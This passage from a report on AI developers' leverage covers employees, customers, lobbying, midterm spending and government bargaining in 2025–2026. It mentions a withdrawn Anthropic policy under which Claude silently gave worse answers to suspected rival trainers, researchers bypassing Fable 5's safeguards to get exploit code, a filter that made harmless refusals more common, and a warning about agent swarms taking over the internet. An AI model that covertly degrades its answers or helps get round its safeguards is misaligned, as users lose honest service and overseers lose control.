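Developers also have leverage over their staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it.

AI weakens employees' threats to resign by making those who stay more productive. In November 2023, only a few dozen OpenAI employees did not sign the letter threatening to resign, far too few to run the company. If AI agents had let each of them do the work of twenty colleagues, the directors could plausibly have kept OpenAI going and left Altman at Microsoft.

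That point has not arrived, since most code changes at Google DeepMind, for example, still need human help. In the meantime, leverage is likely to shift towards the smaller number of people whose judgement AI cannot yet replace. Each of them may gain bargaining power, but a company can satisfy twenty people with money or promotions much more easily than 700.

Anthropic's employees also have formal votes, which do not depend on how much work they do. But only employees hold the special shares, and management decides whom to employ. A much smaller workforce of people the founders chose to keep would be a less independent check on them.

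If employees lose the leverage they get from threatening to quit, the formal rules about who controls a company will matter more. At SpaceX and Meta, this would strengthen Musk and Zuckerberg, who already hold voting control. At Anthropic and OpenAI, it could strengthen the directors against the chief executive, because a board could dismiss its chief executive without needing most of the staff to accept the decision.

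## Leverage over customers and rival businesses

A business that builds its product on another company's AI model depends on the developer to keep supplying the model on affordable terms, which gives the developer leverage. Since the start of 2025, developers have used this leverage in several ways, sometimes against competitors.

### Price, rationing and terms of use

A developer can raise the price of a model that customers have already built on, even though a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. In June 2025 Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its cheaper models, from preview to full release. It doubled the input price to 30 cents per million tokens and set a single output price of $2.50. Output had previously cost 60 cents without the model's optional reasoning mode and $3.50 with it, so the output price roughly quadrupled for customers who didn't use reasoning and fell for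 those who did. Customers who could accept weaker answers could switch to Flash-Lite, a new, cheaper model that Google also offered.

A developer that is short of compute can limit use instead of raising prices. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had capped usage during peak hours, and that OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. Amodei had signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute. Rationing gives a developer strong leverage only when every supplier is short, because customers can otherwise switch to a rival with spare capacity.

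Terms of use let a developer decide who may use its model and for what purposes. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operated. Its ban on using Claude to train competing models led to a separate dispute. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a rival system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski is not neutral, since he wants a publicly backed alternative to the frontier companies, but the secrecy was a real problem. Customers who get subtly worse answers may blame their own work instead of looking elsewhere, as they would know to do after a refusal.

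### Cutting off a customer, or competing with one

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf makes software for programmers, and the press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted to save scarce compute for lasting customers. Windsurf bought some Claude capacity through other suppliers and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another startup bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

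Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. OpenAI lost little because it had its own models, whereas Windsurf depended on a supplier that could withdraw its product's main model within a week.

A developer can also start selling to its customers' customers. Anysphere built its code editor, Cursor, largely around Claude. In February 2025 Anthropic released its own programming agent, Claude Code, and by November its annualized revenue from the product had reached $1 billion. Anthropic was then supplying Cursor's most important input while competing for Cursor's users.

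*AI Neutrality* (2026) describes an inherent conflict of interest when a developer supplies models to applications that compete with its own. Such a developer sets its rival's largest cost and can give its own application the newest model first. The paper proposes a neutrality requirement for developers that supply other companies' applications, modelled on the net neutrality rules once proposed for broadband providers. Claude Code's growth isn't evidence that Anthropic used either advantage against Cursor, since programmers may have preferred Claude Code. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, could also respond by building its own coding models. It released one in October 2025 and built a later one on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

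### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing because it wanted defenders to find and repair software flaws before attackers had a comparable model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

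Anthropic chose the first users. Its eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware companies Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time.

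In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations where a breach of their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

By then the US government also had a say in who could use Anthropic's Mythos. The White House had opposed an earlier plan to add about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House cited security and a shortage of compute, although Anthropic told Axios that compute was "not a constraint". After a US export order in June, some early users kept access to the preview while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of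 Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

The most direct advantage for participants was time. The roughly 50 initial participants had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, and they could start repairing their own systems months before anyone outside could run the same search. Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, which was testing restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Axios that participants would also share lessons with one another and with the developers.

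The preview was also better at work unrelated to security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it scored 64.7 percent on a test of expert-level questions, compared with 53.1 percent for the next best model, and 80 percent, compared with 38.7 percent, on a test of searching very long documents. Anthropic intended the access for defensive security, but a company that spends two months learning to manage such a model will probably use the public version better.

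The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents in cloud services, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. It gives Mythos as its example, and says such early partnerships can create hidden switching costs and an undue competitive advantage. The Mythos launch partners include large incumbents in all four sectors: the three largest cloud companies, the makers of the main commercial operating systems, two leading security vendors and the largest American bank.

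The early users' size was also the reason to start with them, because a flaw in Windows endangers far more people than a flaw in a startup's product. Customers of smaller companies also benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs shared software. The case for favouring CrowdStrike over a smaller security vendor is weaker, since the two compete for the same clients and the smaller one could also have used the model to protect those clients. The OECD does not measure how much business the early users gained, so its concern is a reasonable inference from who got early access rather than a finding.

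Banking is one test of how long such an advantage lasts. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reports that by late April, four large American banks besides JPMorgan had access to Anthropic's Mythos. British banks did not, and the governor of the Bank of England complained publicly. A week later OpenAI gave nine British banks a competing model, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*. DIGIT adds that the British government's AI Security Institute found "a similar level of performance" in the two models on simulated tasks. British banks were delayed, but they did not have to wait for Anthropic to give them access.

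Anthropic has since narrowed what it withholds. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the restricted model is the same underlying system as Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use with safeguards that limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. On a test of scientific work by agents, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as the preview did. Anthropic still decides which applicants qualify, but people without access are no longer a full model generation behind in general ability.

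### Personal agents as a gateway

A personal agent can browse the web, buy things and send email for its user. If people come to rely on one, other businesses may need its developer's approval to reach them. Suppose someone asks an agent to order running shoes. The agent compares a few shops and buys from one, and the shops it never considered have no chance to show their prices or products. The developer could charge shops a commission, favour those that pay for placement, or steer purchases to its own store.

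George Colville describes this danger in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026), which summarises *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* by the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. Colville expects agents to hold so much personal data that a dominant company could also help sellers charge each person the most they would pay. Competition would restrain these abuses if users could easily switch agents. But Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect their agents to email, calendars and messaging services that people already use, while a newcomer's agent would start without those connections.

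Agents of this kind have only recently reached ordinary consumers. Colville reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents since the middle of 2026, including OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers in March, so the potential audience is large, but people who have an agent will not necessarily let it shop for them.

France's competition authority published an opinion on the market in July, after an inquiry that began in January. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports the authority's finding that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. Because the new personal agents came out later, the figure must mostly reflect the use of chatbots. The authority also put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit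 for 87 percent of the product-search questions but cited it in only 1 percent of those answers. The authority warned that the test was not statistically significant. Still, users who can't see what a recommendation is based on will find it hard to notice when payment has influenced it.

For now, agents control little commerce. The French authority estimated that they supply less than 5 percent of the traffic to French shopping sites, and forecast nearly 25 percent by 2030. Walmart reportedly found that visits were a third as likely to lead to a sale through checkout inside ChatGPT as through ordinary links to its own site. Large sellers can also resist agents, as Amazon did when it sued to keep Perplexity's shopping agents off its site (FitzGerald 2026, *The Corner Newsletter*). A small shop that needs every customer is less free to refuse them.

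*Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* treats agents steering demand as a distant risk and established platforms shutting out other companies' agents as a more immediate one. The evidence so far supports that ranking. In June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp while its investigation continued. The Commission has also drafted measures to open Google's Android to competing AI services, which Bruegel (2026) regards as the first important test of whether the EU will use its powers to stop the market from tipping. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points instead to frequent model releases and a continuing race for the lead as signs of intense rivalry. That rivalry is real, but a better agent still can't compete for a platform's users if the platform blocks it.

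### How easily customers can leave

Businesses often change models but rarely change suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical managers in 2025 and found that 11 percent had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, found that 37 percent of the 100 companies it surveyed that year used five or more models. Using several models gives a business less protection from a supplier's leverage if one model handles most of its usage, as was true of most firms in the Azure data that Demirer and colleagues studied.

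Open-weight models are far cheaper than closed ones. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens for V3.2, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5. A job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens would have cost $1.26 with DeepSeek and $40 with Anthropic. However, DeepSeek's weaker model might need more attempts, and these prices don't include the work of switching. A company has to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and security checks, and find out where the new model fails. A user who switches agents may also lose a long record of preferences and past tasks.

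A customer can estimate a developer's leverage by comparing what it would lose without the model with how much of that loss another supplier could make good:

leverage = loss from being cut off − what the next best supplier recovers

A hypothetical software company earns $10 million a month from a product built on one developer's model, so it would lose $120 million over a year without any model. Switching to the next best supplier would cost $5 million and take two months, during which the product would earn nothing. The company would then keep 80 percent of its earnings, or $80 million over the remaining ten months. Switching would therefore recover $75 million of the $120 million, and the remaining $45 million is the developer's leverage. The company would be better off accepting any price rise that adds less than $45 million over the year than switching.

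If the company had already tested the second supplier and could switch at once, it would recover $96 million, and the leverage would fall to $24 million. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $21 million a year to keep the alternative ready. If no other supplier had a usable model, the leverage would be the full $120 million.

The developer also has something to lose by carrying out a threat to cut this customer off. If it makes $20 million a year in profit from the customer, it would lose that much in an ordinary market. In a compute shortage, however, it could sell the same capacity to someone else the next day.

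## Lobbying, campaign money and the writing of AI rules

AI developers can influence lawmakers and regulators by spending money on lobbying and elections, supplying expertise that officials lack, or threatening to take investment and jobs elsewhere. The spending is the best documented of these because American law requires companies and campaign committees to disclose much of it, though the disclosures don't show what it achieved.

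### Lobbying budgets

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic spend less but are catching up. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, almost as much as Google's half-year total, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

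*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying spending, $1.97 million according to Quartz (2026), would have paid for about 46 minutes of its compute. A frontier developer could easily afford ten times its current lobbying budget, so the increase mainly shows how much the companies think Washington now matters to them.

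Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists seven lobbyists and more than a dozen bills, on subjects including chip exports, children's safety and military AI. The lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. But companies don't have to disclose how much they spent on each bill or which side they took, so the filing alone doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted stricter or weaker rules.

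### The midterm campaigns

Much of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks that disagree about regulation.

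The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network has moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

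Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated group, Public First Action, as Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Anthropic's donation is more than eleven times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. The condition matters less than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donations on elections.

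Much of the AI industry's money opposes strict rules, but Anthropic has donated in support of regulation. The head of an AI safety group overstated when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

Meta has concentrated on state elections, which federal campaign filings mostly don't cover. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate committee for California. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million in all.

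### What the money won

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, about 42 percent of their primary spending. Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat Bores without clearly gaining a vote for its own policy.

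The table gives Stan's figures and those in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, for some of the most closely watched races. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
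| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |
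| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |

Both networks had wins and losses. The most expensive loss was Bores's race, on which Public First spent roughly $15 million. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then the industry had pulled back. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in total on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

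Spending on safe seats inflates a political group's success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI groups copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The losses are also only weak evidence that AI money backfired. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats that night (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*), and most of the AI-backed candidates in close races were Republicans, many of whom would have lost anyway.

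According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future wanted its spending to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules as well as win seats. If other legislators saw $8 million of attacks on Bores and quietly dropped their own bills, the spending succeeded in a way that election results don't show. Nobody has measured whether this happened. Bores thinks the attacks drew attention to AI as an issue, which would have made it harder for others to ignore.

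Opponents of state AI regulation have had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. California enacted a safety law, SB 53, that September with Anthropic's support, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December after narrowing it. But opponents did get an executive order that month telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. All of this happened before the super PACs spent most of their money, so it can't show how that spending affected policy.

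### Expertise and the September proposal

Officials who write technical rules need people who can explain what AI systems do. The developers know the most about their own unreleased models, and they choose much of what outsiders see. Government testers such as AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States give officials a second opinion, but they often depend on the developers for access to models before release.

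In September 2026 the heads of the leading developers used their authority as experts to make an unusual request for a slowdown in AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international rules. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed in social media posts, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

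Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Such a forecast puts lawmakers in a difficult position because the person making it has evidence they lack and a commercial interest in how they respond.

Amodei wanted the government to let rival developers coordinate a slower pace without breaking antitrust law. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

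At the end of the month, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that they promised four layers of internal controls and independent audits, but left open whether the promises would become law. Chen mentions no limit on the pace of development, Amodei's main request. The FTC then opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, days after President Trump praised the industry's ability to police itself, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026).

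Around the same time, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in a letter to pass laws on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition.

The companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Four of the most powerful people in the industry had publicly agreed on a slowdown but could not get the government to help them carry it out.

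### Safety or entrenchment

Critics think a slowdown would protect the leading companies. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports the argument that a freeze among the largest developers could consolidate those companies' power just as others are trying to catch up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

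Safety rules can also favour large companies because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's budget. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.05 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute at its third-quarter rate, but nearly 5 percent of MiniMax's total spending at its 2025 rate. A startup with 40 employees might not be able to pay.

But lawmakers can write rules that spare newcomers. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic supported the law when it was still much smaller than OpenAI, which is weak evidence against the view that it began supporting regulation only after taking the lead.

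Amodei's defenders reply that no developer can safely slow down alone. A company could legally do so, but it would lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and a less careful developer might take the lead. In a hypothetical example, two developers each earn $10 billion a year if both race and $12 billion if both slow down, because they save on training. If only one slows down, it earns $4 billion and the other earns $15 billion. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if they slowed down together than if they both raced.

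Two companies that want to fix prices face the same incentives. Each would gain by undercutting the other, so they need an agreement. The developers' need for a binding agreement is therefore equally good evidence of a sincere safety plan and of a cartel.

American law is strict about agreements between competitors because companies have used good causes as cover before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services. A direct agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay better models would be legally very risky without some form of official approval.

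Still, the companies may not need a broad exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. The Defense Production Act also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. A narrow agreement under government supervision would address much of the safety argument for an exemption, while giving companies less opportunity to coordinate prices or divide up customers than a broad exemption would.

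The details of a proposal would help to show which motive is stronger. A cap on how capable any model may be would let followers catch up with the leaders, while a limit on everyone's rate of progress would preserve the leaders' advantage. In his essay, Amodei called for "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement", which sounds more like a limit on the rate of progress, though much would depend on how the rules treated developers below the frontier. If open-weight developers four months behind could keep going while the leaders paused, they would catch up in about four months, so leaders who accepted such a rule would be giving up a valuable advantage.

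It also matters whether a slowdown covers models that developers use only internally. If it delayed public releases but let the leaders keep training better models for their own research, they could extend their lead without outsiders knowing. A sincere plan would cover training and internal use, let outside auditors check both, and let a public body decide the pace. Price data would also help, because a slowdown in new capabilities gives companies no reason to stop competing on the price of existing models. A sudden rise in those prices without a shortage of compute would support the critics.

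None of this evidence exists yet, because the companies have not agreed on a detailed plan. Ferguson's suspicion is a good reason to refuse a blanket exemption, but not a narrow one that a public authority could withdraw.

### The threat to build elsewhere

Developers can also pressure a government by threatening to leave. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to move. It is hard to tell whether either episode changed what officials did.

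A threat to take a data centre elsewhere works only on people who want it, and in November 2026 many American voters did not. They voted against data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution. The anger spread to other races, including one in South Carolina where Darline Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that the backlash helped Democrats win.

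These votes are better evidence of public opinion than the defeats of AI-backed candidates, because voters were deciding directly on data centres rather than choosing between parties. But the votes probably overstate national opposition, since measures usually reach the ballot where residents are already angry, and places that welcome the tax revenue have less reason to hold a vote.

The measures also govern only where companies can build, not what a model may do or who may use it. A developer refused in one county can look for land in another, but each refusal leaves fewer suitable sites, so communities that would still accept a data centre can demand more in return.

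## Bargaining power between governments and developers

National governments can stop buying a developer's models, forbid it to sell them to foreigners, or restrict its supply of chips. Developers can refuse to supply a model on the terms a government wants, and they largely decide how much officials learn about it before release. Both sides used these powers in 2026.

### Claude and the Pentagon

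Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court's account of what followed. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. In a statement that day, Amodei said officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its limits.

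On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. The label bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Each side could manage without the other. The whole contract was worth about eight days of sales at Anthropic's revenue rate at the start of 2026, and by the end of July that rate had grown about sevenfold despite the dispute. The department had another supplier in OpenAI, which signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Still, the department allowed itself up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests that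 it could not replace the model immediately.

The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing.

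On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The department had acted at once on grounds of urgency, which is hard to reconcile with a 180-day deadline, although removing software from military systems can take months even when the danger is real. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted in November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

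Neither side has given way. The department punished Anthropic for refusing but did not get the terms it demanded, and even if Anthropic won completely in court, the military would not have to buy Claude again. The ruling matters more to companies that depend on defence contracts than to Anthropic. A contractor that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon could hardly have refused as Anthropic did.

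### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that, under the order, security agencies design a classified test of cyber capabilities, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to qualify for review. Developers of qualifying models can then give officials access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it is not intended to create a licensing requirement.

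The table combines the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) with press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed some safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
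| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5, which returns the next day |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| August | The administration completes the voluntary framework but does not publish it |

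The Commerce Department's letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the requirement as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

Accounts of the days before the letter differ. An administration official told Axios the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and that they had not objected. Both could be true if officials changed their minds after Amazon's call.

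The published evidence of danger was thin. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Officials may have had other evidence that they did not publish.

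Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was mainly punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI received a request two weeks later. But OpenAI's request came before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after launching.

Anthropic conceded far more than the government did. It obeyed the suspension order within hours, although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It then trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though this meant refusing harmless requests more often. It also promised officials earlier access to important models, staff to work with government testers, and significant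 compute.

The company had little to threaten the government with. It could have sued, as it had over the Pentagon's label, but a case might have lasted much longer than the ban. It was also preparing to go public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would have worried that the government could switch off its products at will.

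### Voluntary review after June

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied without an order and began with around 20 companies. It said it saw cooperation as the best route to a wider release, but publicly objected to making the arrangement permanent.

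The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that such cooperation is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also concludes that the order created licensing in practice. A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying the government does not approve private companies' releases. But CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites two people who said officials were choosing which organisations got the newest models early.

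In October, Conner (2026) examined the unpublished framework in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal journal Lawfare. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy adds to the government's bargaining power because a company that doesn't know the rules cannot easily show that officials have broken them.

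The framework's value for safety also depends on whether developers can refuse to take part without consequences, which is unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps if major developers decline or if the reviews are too short to find the risks. The least careful developers may refuse if they face no consequences, but imposing consequences would give the president a licensing system that Congress never authorised.

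Review can also delay the leading developers' releases. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months, so a delay of the full 30 days would use up a quarter of that lead. Developers could avoid most of the delay by submitting a model for review while they prepared to launch it.

The September accord between the White House and six companies puts less pressure on developers. It is nonbinding, and officials and executives did not set its first deadlines until 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of that month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

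### Cryptography research

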